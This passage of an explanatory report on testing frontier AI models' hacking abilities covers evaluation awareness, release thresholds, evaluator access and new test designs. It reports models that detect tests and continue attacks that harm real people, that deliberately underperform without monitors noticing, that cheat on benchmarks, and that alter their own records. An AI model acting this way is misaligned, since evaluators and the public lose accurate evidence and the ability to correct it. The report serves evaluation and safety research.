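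AISI found similar reasoning in its own incident. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that a maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file meant for AI coding assistants, although human programmers use them too. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Six of the seven models in the experiment also frequently continued an attack in situations where they said, when asked directly, that it would harm real people.

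This reasoning has little effect on some capability results, because an agent that breaks into a server has shown that it can, whatever it believes about the server. The reasoning may matter more in tests of evasion, since an agent that thinks nobody is watching has less reason to hide its activity.

The damage is greater for tests of whether a model would attack outsiders at all, because evaluators must run them in simulations for safety. In Anthropic's replication of its Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But the newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in the replication. The 30% rate could overstate the danger if those models would behave better when they knew the targets were real.

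A low rate is no easier to interpret. Opus 5.5 never attacked in AISI's experiment, perhaps partly because it more often suspected that the test was about its alignment. AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of that experiment because the model recognised simulations too often for the results to be reliable. In April, AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had even identified the institute by name and inferred who was operating it.

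Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model's output describes its surroundings as simulated. Mythos 5's output described the maintainer it was trying to deceive as simulated, but the maintainer was real.

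## How test results enter release decisions

Once a developer has test results it trusts, it must decide whether to release the model, who may use it, and what safeguards it needs. The largest developers tie this decision to capability thresholds set in advance. If a model reaches a threshold, the developer can usually still release it, but only with stronger safeguards, and must judge whether its existing safeguards are strong enough.

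### Where developers draw the lines

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two thresholds for hacking. A model reaches one of them, called High, if it removes the bottlenecks that limit how many attacks people can carry out. It could do this by automating complete attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real attacks.

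OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways a model can reach the upper threshold, Critical. Either it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. A model at High needs safeguards before OpenAI releases it, while a model at Critical also needs them during development, so OpenAI has to restrict what its own staff do with it.

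Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the cyber threshold if its help with high-impact cyberattacks is enough to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The company also sets lower alert thresholds to give warning before a model reaches that point. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no formal threshold for hacking in its May 2025 version, which listed cyber operations only as an ability to investigate. Both companies revise their policies often, so the rules in force at the end of 2026 may differ.

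A developer can also act without a formal threshold. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it considered the model so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth over $100 million to secure critical software, according to Epoch AI.

OpenAI's definitions are easier to test because they describe what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's also requires an estimate of what attackers would do with it. But OpenAI's definitions can miss some danger. An agent that stole Marlow & Finch's furniture designs unaided would not reach Critical, because the company's network is barely protected. Criminals could still do a lot of harm with that agent, since thousands of companies are no better protected.

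### Showing that a model has crossed a line, and ruling it out

One success on a demanding enough task can show that a model has reached a threshold. To show that a model is still below it, a developer needs a failure it can trust. Developers usually choose a task much easier than anything the threshold requires, so that any model above the threshold could certainly do it. If the model fails even after evaluators have tried hard to elicit its best performance, it is probably well below the threshold.

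Suppose evaluators want to show that an agent can't copy the designs at Marlow & Finch. If the agent has the sales assistant's password and still can't find the shared file server, they can be fairly confident that it can't copy the designs, but if it finds the server, they learn very little about whether it could reach the design office.

When a model saturates a test suite by solving every puzzle in it, the developer can therefore no longer cite failures on those puzzles as a reason to think the model can't break into a hardened network, although solving them doesn't prove that it can. OpenAI used a private set of CTF challenges and a public benchmark called CVE-Bench to assess the High threshold, but has now retired both because models had saturated them.

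OpenAI can still make this kind of argument for biology, where it sets provisional marks that a model would need to reach before the company worried about its Critical threshold. One test involves predicting how mutations affect a protein's function. The mark for that test is 0.60, and GPT-6 Astra's best score was 0.40. The marks are rough, since OpenAI based them on internal discussions and a survey of 14 experts, but Astra fell short of all of them.

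Astra also failed many hacking tasks, including more than half of those in ExploitGym, but these failures couldn't rule out a Critical rating. Many of the flaws in ExploitGym may be impossible to exploit, and a model that fails to exploit them could still break into hardened systems through other flaws.

A failed test is also informative only if the model was trying. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can deliberately do badly on a test without OpenAI's monitors noticing. This finding comes mostly from experiments in which OpenAI pushed Astra to evade the monitors, so it doesn't show that Astra does this on its own. But it means monitoring a model's reasoning isn't enough to establish that a low score is genuine.

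### How OpenAI decided about Astra

After only a few days of internal tests, OpenAI made its first decision about Astra on the night of 6 August 2026, concluding that it could not rule out Critical. It announced this the next day, then paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. Staff had evidently been using the model under controls that OpenAI now considered too weak.

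On 1 September, OpenAI said that Astra met the threshold, and it released the model two days later. OpenAI cited Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, its results on newer browser flaws, and the attacks it had developed against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

This is strong evidence that Astra can defeat good protections, but weaker evidence that it meets the threshold as worded. The first condition requires success against "many" hardened critical systems. OpenAI described two such successes in its expert-led tests, and Irregular saw none against targets it considered fully hardened. OpenAI therefore had to extrapolate from a few systems to many. This was reasonable because testing dozens of hardened systems would have taken far longer, and wrongly concluding that Astra fell below the threshold could have done much more harm than the opposite mistake.

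After the designation, the release decision depended on the safeguards. OpenAI first limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and planned to add approved defenders later. It also trained the model to refuse more reliably. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of prompts designed to trick models into helping with attacks, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

A 91.5% refusal rate offers less protection when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, eight attempts would have about a 51% chance of producing at least one success. The public version also has filters and account monitoring, so the attacker's odds there should be lower.

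Testing safeguards reverses the usual problem with capability tests. One successful trick proves that a safeguard can fail, but somebody may still find a trick that works after any number of refusals. OpenAI acknowledged a similar limit in its alignment tests six days after the release, when it added to Astra's system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

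OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation on the safeguards, and the company's leadership then decided they were sufficient. OpenAI published a summary of the report behind that decision but withheld details that could help attackers. Outsiders can therefore see roughly what OpenAI considered but can't check its judgement.

*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published in December, reports AISI's findings on Zero Energy. The findings support the Critical rating, mainly under the second condition, but do not prove it is correct, because the range had faults and no human defenders. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra almost three months earlier, so the findings could only confirm the decision after it was made.

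### How little time outside evaluators get

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out Critical for Astra |
| 1 September | OpenAI designates Astra as Critical |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra |
| 10 to 13 November | AISI tests a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra |
| 17 November | OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra |
| 1 December | AISI publishes its results for both models |

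AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra only slightly earlier relative to its release. It had four days for the tests, and four days later OpenAI launched the model and published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). AISI's early guidance had allowed several weeks for a deep investigation.

Four days were enough because GPT-6.2 Astra was fast and AISI could run many attempts in parallel. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, so four days would fit two such runs in a row. If the first attempts had revealed a fault in the range, AISI would have had little time to repair it and start again. Evaluators need more time as tests get longer, and attacks on well-protected systems may take an agent days.

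The public got AISI's results two weeks after the launch. Some delay is hard to avoid, because evaluators have to read the logs, check for cheating and remove details that would help an attacker. A late public report does less harm if evaluators can first share their findings privately with the developer and the government. But customers and other companies still have to rely on the developer's account for the first weeks after a launch.

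Short windows are common. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that AISI and another evaluator, Apollo, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They argue that outside evaluators need time, information and deeper access to the model, and they describe three levels of access:

| Level | What evaluators can do or see | When it may be suitable |
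|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Give the model tasks and read its output, with minimal background information | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| Grey-box | See some of the model's internal workings, with substantial information | Significant jumps in ability |
| White-box | Examine the whole model and train it further, with comprehensive information | Step changes, or releases that depend on the results |

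Access to a version without safeguards can still count as black-box access, because evaluators see only the model's inputs and outputs. With grey-box access, they might also see the probabilities the model assigned to different next words, which can make results depend less on luck. With white-box access, they could train the model on hacking tasks, as an attacker with stolen weights might. If the model still failed after that training, this would be much better evidence that it lacked the ability.

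If the developer shares its own test results, evaluators can concentrate on what it missed instead of repeating its tests. Charnock and colleagues also want evaluators to keep access to the model they tested after newer versions replace it, so that others can repeat the tests.

They consider two main counterarguments: evaluators could leak secrets or misuse the model, and supervising them takes up developers' staff time. They conclude that safeguards borrowed from other industries can probably deal with both. They wrote this in January, before agents in AISI's tests acted against real people in July. That incident showed that deeper access can be dangerous even if every evaluator is honest. In August, OpenAI said it would give its outside testers recommended security controls for high-risk work.

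### What governments have asked for

US federal agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified process for benchmarking frontier models, according to *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026). The White House's voluntary framework followed in August but was still unpublished a month later.

Developers are less likely to train on classified tests by accident, and attackers can't study them. But outside researchers can't tell whether the tasks are realistic, broken or already too easy. Public benchmarks saturated within months, and a classified one could too without anyone outside government knowing. The framework is voluntary, so a developer could also decline to take part.

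The European Union's code of practice for developers of general-purpose models calls for giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock and his co-authors proposed their three levels partly because the code doesn't specify what "appropriate" means in practice.

Governments could also ask for outside audits, which check a developer's procedures rather than its models. An auditor could find out whether OpenAI ran the tests its policy requires and whether its leaders saw the results. That would help, since outsiders currently have to take most of this on trust. But a company can follow its procedures and still use tests that have become too easy for its models, and an auditor would notice only if the audit covered the quality of the tests.

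### How long a warning lasts

A test result for a closed model also gives early warning of what open-weight models may soon be able to do. AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses. In July it put the gap at four to seven months, but cautioned that this did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the big jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring.

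In tests by CAISI and AISI, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 never took full control on ExploitBench. Moonshot then said it had deliberately reduced the hacking ability of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). It released the model in October and the weights in November.

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported on 8 December that Kimi matched Mythos 5, released in June, on three new ranges with stronger security than AISI's early ones. Neither model finished Zero Energy. Kimi was released four months after Mythos 5, and its weights were published five months after, so AISI concluded that the lag had broadly held.

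Kimi K3.1 Pro finished 3 of 10 runs on Doing Life, one of the new ranges, and Mythos 5 finished 2, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). These samples are too small to show which model is better, with 95% confidence intervals for the success rates of 7% to 65% for Kimi and 3% to 56% for Mythos 5. The comparable results on all three ranges are more convincing than the score on any one.

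In *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, Faisal (2026) describes Doing Life, a simulation of a small company that follows basic security guidance, with antivirus software on every machine and signed network traffic. He gives a cost of about $42 per successful run. If that figure excludes failed runs, and each of the seven failed runs cost as much as each of the three successful ones, an attacker would pay about $140 per success.

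AISI had to switch off Mythos 5's safeguards, but it tested Kimi K3.1 Pro as released, and Kimi refused nothing. Moonshot's changes may have removed some ability that AISI's ranges did not test, or kept the model from scoring even higher, but they did not keep it below the level of a leading closed model from June.

If the same lag applied to the Astra models, an open-weight model would match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027, and GPT-6.2 Astra between mid-March and mid-June. This fits the NCSC's expectation that open-weight models will probably reach similar ability during 2027. But AISI published its results almost three months into the preparation time for GPT-6 Astra. Companies that waited for independent confirmation before improving their security would have had one to four months left, compared with five to eight for those that acted on OpenAI's August announcement.

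Other closed models can catch up even faster. Within about a month, GPT-5.5 nearly matched Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). A developer that restricts access to its model may therefore give defenders only a few weeks unless its competitors do the same. But a competing closed model is less of a problem than an open-weight one because its developer can still monitor and block users.

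### Acting on a trend or waiting for proof

Some precautions only work if developers take them before a model passes the test. Better security, for example, can't recover weights that have already been stolen. Two cases support the view that developers should act on trends. OpenAI was already using Astra internally when it found that the model might be Critical. Models also solved AISI's Zero Energy range much sooner than the institute expected, and a developer that had waited for that result before strengthening its safeguards would have been too late.

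The opposing view is that thresholds should rest on what a model has demonstrably done. Forecasts are often wrong, and AISI's estimate of the doubling time for hacking ability fell from 8 months to 4.7 in a single winter. Demonstrated abilities are also easier for outsiders to check. A developer could use a forecast to justify almost any decision, and might welcome the publicity from calling its own model dangerous. Epoch AI reports that sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating about Mythos Preview, partly because GPT-5.5 scored about as well on a range of tests and its launch did not lead to a catastrophe.

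The lack of a catastrophe is weak evidence about what the models can do, because GPT-5.5 had safeguards and an attack may take months to plan or discover. But the sceptics are right that unnecessary precautions do harm. OpenAI warned that Astra's safety checks could slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work. If developers restrict a model because of an ability it doesn't have, the restriction takes a tool from defenders without making anyone safer.

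The two views conflict less if developers match the precaution to the evidence. Protecting weights and monitoring internal use barely affect outsiders, so a trend should be enough to justify them. Restricting customers' access affects outsiders more and should require better evidence, but a developer that can no longer rule out a dangerous ability already has some of that evidence. OpenAI took roughly this approach with Astra. It tightened its internal controls when it couldn't rule out Critical, then set the terms of public access after more tests. The release came just under four weeks after the first announcement.

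That approach works only while models have a higher threshold left to cross. OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 Astra and its sister model GPT-6.2 Sol as Critical, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy almost three times as fast as GPT-6 Astra, yet both are rated Critical because that is OpenAI's highest level. A much stronger model would also be rated Critical, so OpenAI would have to decide what extra protection it needed without a new threshold to prompt the decision.

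## Proposals for tests that stay informative as models improve

When a model has OpenAI's top rating or a perfect score, a stronger one can't score any higher. In April 2026 AISI predicted that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish the strongest models. By December, success rates on Zero Energy didn't distinguish the two Astra models either. Using defended networks and current software can delay the problem, but time horizons have the same limit once models solve the longest tasks. Other proposals change what evaluators measure so that a test stays informative after models have solved it.

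### What an attack costs

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed measuring how much cheaper AI makes an attack. They compared this to measuring inflation by tracking the price of a basket of goods, with typical attacks in place of the goods. A model that made attacks much cheaper could be dangerous even if it did nothing that a human expert couldn't do.

They chose seven types of attack for the basket, based on their records of 12,000 attempts to use AI in attacks and on records of other incidents. The seven are phishing, malware, flooding a service until it fails, intercepting other people's traffic, zero-day attacks and two common ways of attacking websites.

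To find the most expensive stages of a cyberattack, the researchers asked ten of Google's offensive security experts about 13 major attacks from 2010 onwards. The experts estimated how many days a typical Google security expert would need to repeat each stage without AI, and the other costs involved. The researchers converted the days into dollars at $500,000 a year, and called a stage a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10% of an attack's total cost.

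| Stage | Attacks where it was a bottleneck, out of 13 | Average share of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization (preparing the malware or exploit) | 9 | 35.9% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% |

If a model made weaponization free and changed nothing else, the average attack would still cost about 64% as much as before. A model would have to help with nearly every stage to make attacks ten times cheaper, which is a good reason to test whole attacks.

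These averages are based on very few estimates. For six of the 13 attacks, only one expert gave figures, though a second expert commented on them. Including the 2020 SolarWinds espionage campaign raised the average cost of the final stage from $16,500 to $525,000.

The researchers then tried the framework on one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, using 50 unpublished challenges from Pattern Labs (now called Irregular). The model solved 11: both trivial ones, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. These scores are now only of historical interest, since the model is almost two years old and could run just 30 commands per challenge.

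The early Gemini model succeeded in 40% of attempts at evasion and similar skills, but only 6% of attempts at exploiting flaws. GPT-6 Astra showed the opposite pattern in Irregular's 2026 tests, with 52% on evasion and 100% on finding and exploiting flaws. The tasks were different, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the stage where AI helps least can change within two years. Evaluators would therefore have to keep updating the basket, and each update would make it harder to compare new results with old ones.

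The framework is meant to produce a final score for how much a model reduces the cost of attacks. The paper gives success rates and a chart of possible savings by stage, but no such score for Gemini. Calculating one would require knowing the cost of each task when done by a person and when done by the model.

### Time, money and tokens per success

Evaluators can already measure the model's half of that comparison. AISI pointed out that most agent evaluations reduce ability to a single number, which leaves out how much computing power the agent was allowed to use. According to Zorz, the two Astra models still differ in cost on Zero Energy, with a median of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

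Comparing these figures with what a person would cost would show how much the models change the economics of an attack. At the salary Rodriguez and colleagues used, an expert who works 2,000 hours a year costs $250 an hour, so GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost about as much as 40 minutes of an expert's time. Nobody knows how long an expert would need on Zero Energy, but AISI estimates 20 hours for The Last Ones, which would cost $5,000 at the same rate. AISI could therefore publish a cost comparison for The Last Ones first.

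Money is an awkward unit for tracking ability because developers set the prices. If OpenAI halved its prices, the cost per success would halve even though the model had not improved. The lower figure would still be correct as a measure of danger, because an attacker would pay less. Token counts are not affected by pricing, but a token from a large model takes more computing power than one from a small model. An agent can also finish sooner by running many copies of itself at once, which may use more tokens overall. Evaluators should report money, tokens and time, since each can improve while another gets worse.

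Cost per success is also undefined for a model that never succeeds. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on Zero Energy, so evaluators can report only how much they spent on its attempts. For models that do succeed, a lower cost eventually makes little difference. An attacker who would pay $168 to steal Marlow & Finch's designs would probably not be much more dangerous if the attack cost $17, unless the saving allowed attacks on thousands of other companies.

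Good cost figures require extra runs, which are expensive for evaluators. AISI has released a free tool, optstop, that keeps repeating a test while the result is uncertain and stops once it is precise or stable enough. This could free up money for tests that models sometimes pass and sometimes fail. Evaluators have to account for the stopping rule in their statistics, because stopping as soon as a result looks good can bias it.

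### A common scale for difficulty

A cost of $168 is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the network was, and AISI could not say how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones. Irregular's SOLVE+ attempts to rate the difficulty of whole scenarios on one scale. It extends SOLVE, which AI developers had used for 18 months to rate challenges about finding and exploiting flaws.

SOLVE+ covers six abilities: finding flaws, developing exploits, reconnaissance, staying hidden, deceiving people, and planning the operation. Irregular divides these into 21 narrower skills. Test designers split the scenario into steps and use reference tables to score the skills in each step from 0 to 10. In the table for how widely the attacker has to search, a step scores 0 if the instructions give the exact target and 10 if the target is well protected and actively hides information.

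A weighted average turns the narrower scores into one score for each ability. The five abilities other than planning are then combined into a score for the step:

step score = ln(e^c₁ + e^c₂ + e^c₃ + e^c₄ + e^c₅ − 4)

The scores for the five abilities are c₁ to c₅, and subtracting 4 ensures that an ability with a score of zero adds nothing. The formula in effect turns each score into an amount of difficulty, adds the amounts and converts the total back to the scale. Each extra point multiplies the difficulty by about 2.7, so the ability with the highest score affects the result most. A step that scores 3.0 for developing an exploit and 1.9 for staying hidden gets 3.2 overall.

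Irregular uses the same method to combine the step scores into a scenario score, then adds one-fifth of the planning score, which can contribute up to two points. In the ten-step Russian espionage example, planning scored 4.2, which added 0.84. The steps contributed about 4.6 of the 5.4 total, although the hardest step scored only 3.4. The total falls in Irregular's medium band (4.0 to 6.9), which is meant for an experienced security researcher.

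Much of this depends on judgement. The designers decide where one step ends and the next begins, and which description in each table fits best. Irregular chose the weights and calls the division by five its current best estimate. It requires a second person to review the scores before it uses a scenario, but both people work for the company that wrote the scenario. Two outside teams could usefully check the method by scoring the same scenario separately and comparing their scores.

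The formula may also underestimate how hard long attacks are for AI. Adding ten steps that each score 3.0 to one step that scores 7.0 raises the combined score to only about 7.2, before the points for planning. Yet an agent that had a 95% chance of success at each of those ten steps and couldn't retry would fail at least one about 40% of the time. The planning points may make up for this, but Irregular has not published model results on scenarios rated with SOLVE+ that would show whether they do.

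The scale measures difficulty for people, which Irregular considers better understood than difficulty for models. For single challenges on real software, its predictions did not match the order of the models' results, so evaluators can't assume that a scenario with a higher score will be harder for a model. Designers also have to divide a scenario into steps before the test, so they can't rate a network with no planned route in advance. AISI could rate Zero Energy only afterwards, from the routes the Astra models found, and another model might find an easier route.

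### Breaking in and moving around inside

AISI could not test how well the models break in from outside because of the router fault in Zero Energy. AISI plans two starting points for the next version of the range, so that it can measure breaking in separately from moving around inside.

At Marlow & Finch, some runs would begin with only the address of the company's website, and others with control of a sales laptop. If the agent always stole the designs when it started with the laptop but never when it started with the website address, the company would know that it relied mainly on its outer defences to stop the attack, and that one careless click by the sales assistant could let an attacker past them.

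Tests that start inside a network can also show whether a particular protection works. *AI attacker blocked by microsegmentation in Anthropic test* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a network divided so that each machine could reach only the systems it needed. The agent started on a deliberately exposed machine, gained administrator rights there and extracted login details, but repeatedly failed to move to protected systems. The account comes from Zero Networks, which sells this kind of protection, and one failure doesn't show that a stronger model or a longer attempt would also fail. Still, the result is more useful to defenders than a failed attack from outside would have been, because it shows which barrier stopped the agent.

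Starting some runs outside the network and others inside it does not raise the test's ceiling, since a strong model could score 100% from both positions. It also requires more runs on the same network. Evaluators can't multiply the two success rates to estimate how often a full attack would work, because an agent that breaks in from outside may learn things that help it later, or use up most of its budget before it gets in. AISI would still need complete runs from outside, and could use the inside runs to help explain failures.

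### Reading what the agents did

Transcripts, the records of an agent's messages and commands, can also explain failures. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* warned that average success rates on their own can hide important differences. CAISI recommends using AI tools to help review transcripts, because people can't read them all and spot checks may miss rare behaviour. If agents cheated in 0.3% of runs, the minimum rate CAISI found on Cybench, a random sample of 100 transcripts would contain no cheating about 74% of the time.

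AISI's *Transect* (2026) explains that a final score reveals little about which approaches an agent tried, where it got stuck or how the test's set-up affected it. To show these details, AISI released a free tool in October 2026 that puts a whole run on one timeline. Some of its scanners extract recorded facts, such as the number of tokens used at each turn. Others use a language model to label what the agent was doing, based on categories that the evaluators define in advance. Each label links to the relevant part of the transcript so that a reviewer can check it.

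Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in a paper also called *Transect*, tried the tool on an agent asked to carry out and write up a machine learning study. The agent delegated work to other agents 79 times, and the run produced almost 13 million tokens. A person would need about 650 hours to read it all, assuming three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute. Transect showed that the agents spent most of their effort on practical work and writing the paper, with little sign of sustained work on developing hypotheses. Someone who read only the finished paper might have missed this pattern.

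The same method could recover some of the information evaluators lose when a range has no planted route. They can't count GPT-5.6 Sol's steps on Zero Energy, but they could record how long it spent on reconnaissance, whether it gained any privileges and what it was trying when it gave up. *From Scores to Process Evidence*, a 2026 ICML talk, describes a similar method in which experts first agree on milestones and success criteria, and software then finds evidence for them to review.

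An unstated time limit can change how models rank on a test. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, GPT-5.1 Codex scored below the older GPT-5 Codex. Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) reran the test and found a gap of 11.4 percentage points. The newer model ran out of time in 49% of cases and the older one in 29%, and the instructions never mentioned a time limit. On tasks where neither model ran out of time, the newer one did better by 7 points. That comparison leaves out many of the slowest tasks, so it doesn't prove that the newer model is better overall, but it does show that the original ranking depended heavily on the time limit. Transluce makes Docent, the tool used for the analysis, and has an interest in showing that it works.

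The AI systems that label transcripts make mistakes. Transect can collect labels from several models and record how far they agree, but Pilditch and colleagues stress that agreement doesn't make a label correct. Five models could all mislabel an agent's work on a decoy as real progress, and only comparison with a human expert's judgement can test for that. Reading transcripts also can't make up for having too few runs, and it doesn't help if the agent has altered the record, as some of OpenAI's agents did in July.

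### How much a model helps people

All these methods measure what an agent does alone. Researchers can run a controlled trial, often called an uplift study, to measure how much a model helps a human attacker. They give some people a model and others only ordinary tools, then compare how well the two groups do. Rodriguez and colleagues list such studies among the main kinds of cyber evaluation and mention Meta's CyberSecEval 3 as an example of testing people and models together.

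RAND's trial shows how quickly test results can go out of date. It found no statistically significant benefit from the chatbots of August 2025, but agents running on newer models later solved every puzzle in the trial. The trial may have been right about chatbots, but anyone who relied on it in 2026 would have badly underestimated what a novice could do.

Trials also need many participants. Suppose 20% of participants succeed without a model and 40% succeed with one. Researchers would need about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. At eight hours each, the limit in RAND's trial, that is almost 1,300 participant hours for one model and one set of tasks. A smaller trial could easily miss a doubling of the success rate, so if it finds no significant difference, that is weak evidence that the model is harmless.

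Other ways to estimate the benefit take fewer resources. Irregular suggests treating a SOLVE+ score as a measure of how much a model helps its user. On this reading, a model that completes an expert-level step gives expert-level ability to whoever runs it. This is reasonable for an agent that needs no guidance, but less so if the user has to notice when the agent has misunderstood the goal or set off an alarm. AISI has published a framework, which it describes as scalable, for measuring how text-based models can assist with three complex fraud and cybercrime scenarios.

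Once agents can finish an attack alone, a more useful trial might compare an agent working by itself with the same agent guided by a novice or by an expert. At Marlow & Finch, the expert might tell the agent to stop guessing passwords before the IT manager notices, while the novice might let it continue. If the agent steals the designs every time in all three conditions, researchers can't use the success rate to tell whether the person helped, and would have to compare costs or the number of alerts.

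### Many networks instead of one

Testing a model on several networks gives a better idea of how it would perform against other companies' networks than repeating the test on one. Suppose a model can always break into half of all well-run networks and never into the other half. Twelve runs on one network would give a score of either 0% or 100%. One run on each of twelve networks would usually give a score near 50%, the model's true success rate.

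A program that automatically generated varied ranges could provide those networks, and generating new ones for each model would also prevent data contamination. The hard part, which Ghanem described at AISI, is placing consistent clues across an entire company. AISI built Inspect Cyber, a free software package, because developers were spending their time writing set-up code instead of designing environments for the agents. It gives them a standard way to create and run tests, but they still have to design the networks themselves.

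Generated ranges would also need checking, because even hand-made challenges contain faults, and a program could repeat one mistake in hundreds of networks. Building each network around a planted attack route would help ensure it could be solved, but the networks might be so similar that models learned the generator's patterns. A sensible first step would be to vary parts of a working range, such as where the passwords are and which machines can reach each other, and see how much the scores change.

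Evaluators would also have to keep the rest of the test setup the same. An account of an international testing exercise by AISI and its partners repeats a finding from earlier exercises that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes". If the generator, the scaffold and the token budget all changed between tests of two models, any of those changes could explain a difference in their scores.

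### Checking against real attacks

Test networks are artificial, however many of them evaluators generate. Evaluators can check their results against records of real attacks, which involve the staff, old systems and defenders that laboratory tests leave out.

Some of this monitoring already exists. Developers can watch how attackers use their models, which can show which stages attackers want help with. For example, the 12,000 attempts behind DeepMind's framework included activity by known hacking groups from more than 20 countries on Google's Gemini. But developers can't see what people do with open-weight models on their own computers, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's results suggest those models are only a few months behind.

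Outsiders can look for traces of AI agents' activity on the public internet. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, searched data from a web archive and a service that scans web addresses. They found signs that AI agents had used aggressive methods to get public data from American government websites, including those of the White House and several states. They also found two crude hacking attempts, one against a US Department of Education site and one against Canada's national library and archives. Both failed, and the researchers found no case of an agent reaching non-public information.

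This is useful evidence that agents try such things outside the laboratory, but we can learn little from it about the most capable attackers. The researchers could see only agents that had left traces in those two sources. A careful attacker would avoid leaving any, so the easiest attempts to find are probably the clumsiest. It is also hard to tell from a log which model an agent was running or how much a person was guiding it.

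Monitoring can still show when laboratory results are misleading in either direction. If models kept failing at evasion in tests while investigators found AI agents that had gone undetected in company networks for months, the tests would clearly be too hard or badly designed. If models did well in tests but nobody saw more attacks, the results would be harder to interpret, because the reason might be good defences, a lack of interested attackers or attacks that nobody had discovered. These checks happen after a model is in use, so they can correct only later release decisions.

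### How the proposals compare

The ratings below are rough judgements. The first column shows whether a method can still distinguish between models that succeed every time. The main safety concern is how much a method increases the risk of agents reaching real systems, as they did in 10 of the 122 runs in AISI's July incident.

| Proposal | Room for stronger models | Cost to build | Comparability over time | Realism | Safety to run |
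|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's attack costs | Good: costs can keep falling | High: needs expert estimates and a test for each costly stage | Fair: the basket needs updating | Fair: based on real incidents, but tried only on separate challenges | Good: small, isolated tests are enough |
| SOLVE+ | Good: scores can go above 10 | Low: rates scenarios that already exist | Fair: depends on the scorers, and the formula may change | Fair: covers whole operations, but not physical access | Good: needs no extra runs |
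| Two starting points | Poor: models could score 100% from both | Medium: one network, but more runs | Fair: repairs make new scores differ from December's | Good: real attackers start from both positions | Fair: needs the same containment as any range |
| Time, money and tokens per success | Good: still ranks models that always succeed | Low: mostly uses figures evaluators already record | Fair: prices and hardware change | Depends on the test | Good: adds little risk to an existing test |
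| Reading transcripts | Good: can show differences behind equal scores | Medium: the tools are free, but experts must check the labels | Fair: the labelling models change | Depends on the test | Good: needs no extra runs and can reveal unsafe behaviour |
| Trials with people | Fair: must measure speed or stealth if the agent always succeeds alone | High: about 160 people in the example | Poor: new models can arrive before the results | Good: includes the person using the model | Fair: participants practise attacks |
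| Automatic ranges | Fair: limited by the hardest network the program can make | High at first, then low | Good if the program stays the same | Fair: consistent clues are hard to generate | Fair: a set-up mistake could affect many networks |
| Monitoring real attacks | Good: has no maximum score | Medium: needs access to good records | Poor: depends on what investigators can see | Good: the targets and defenders are real | Good: starts no new attacks, but harm may already have happened |
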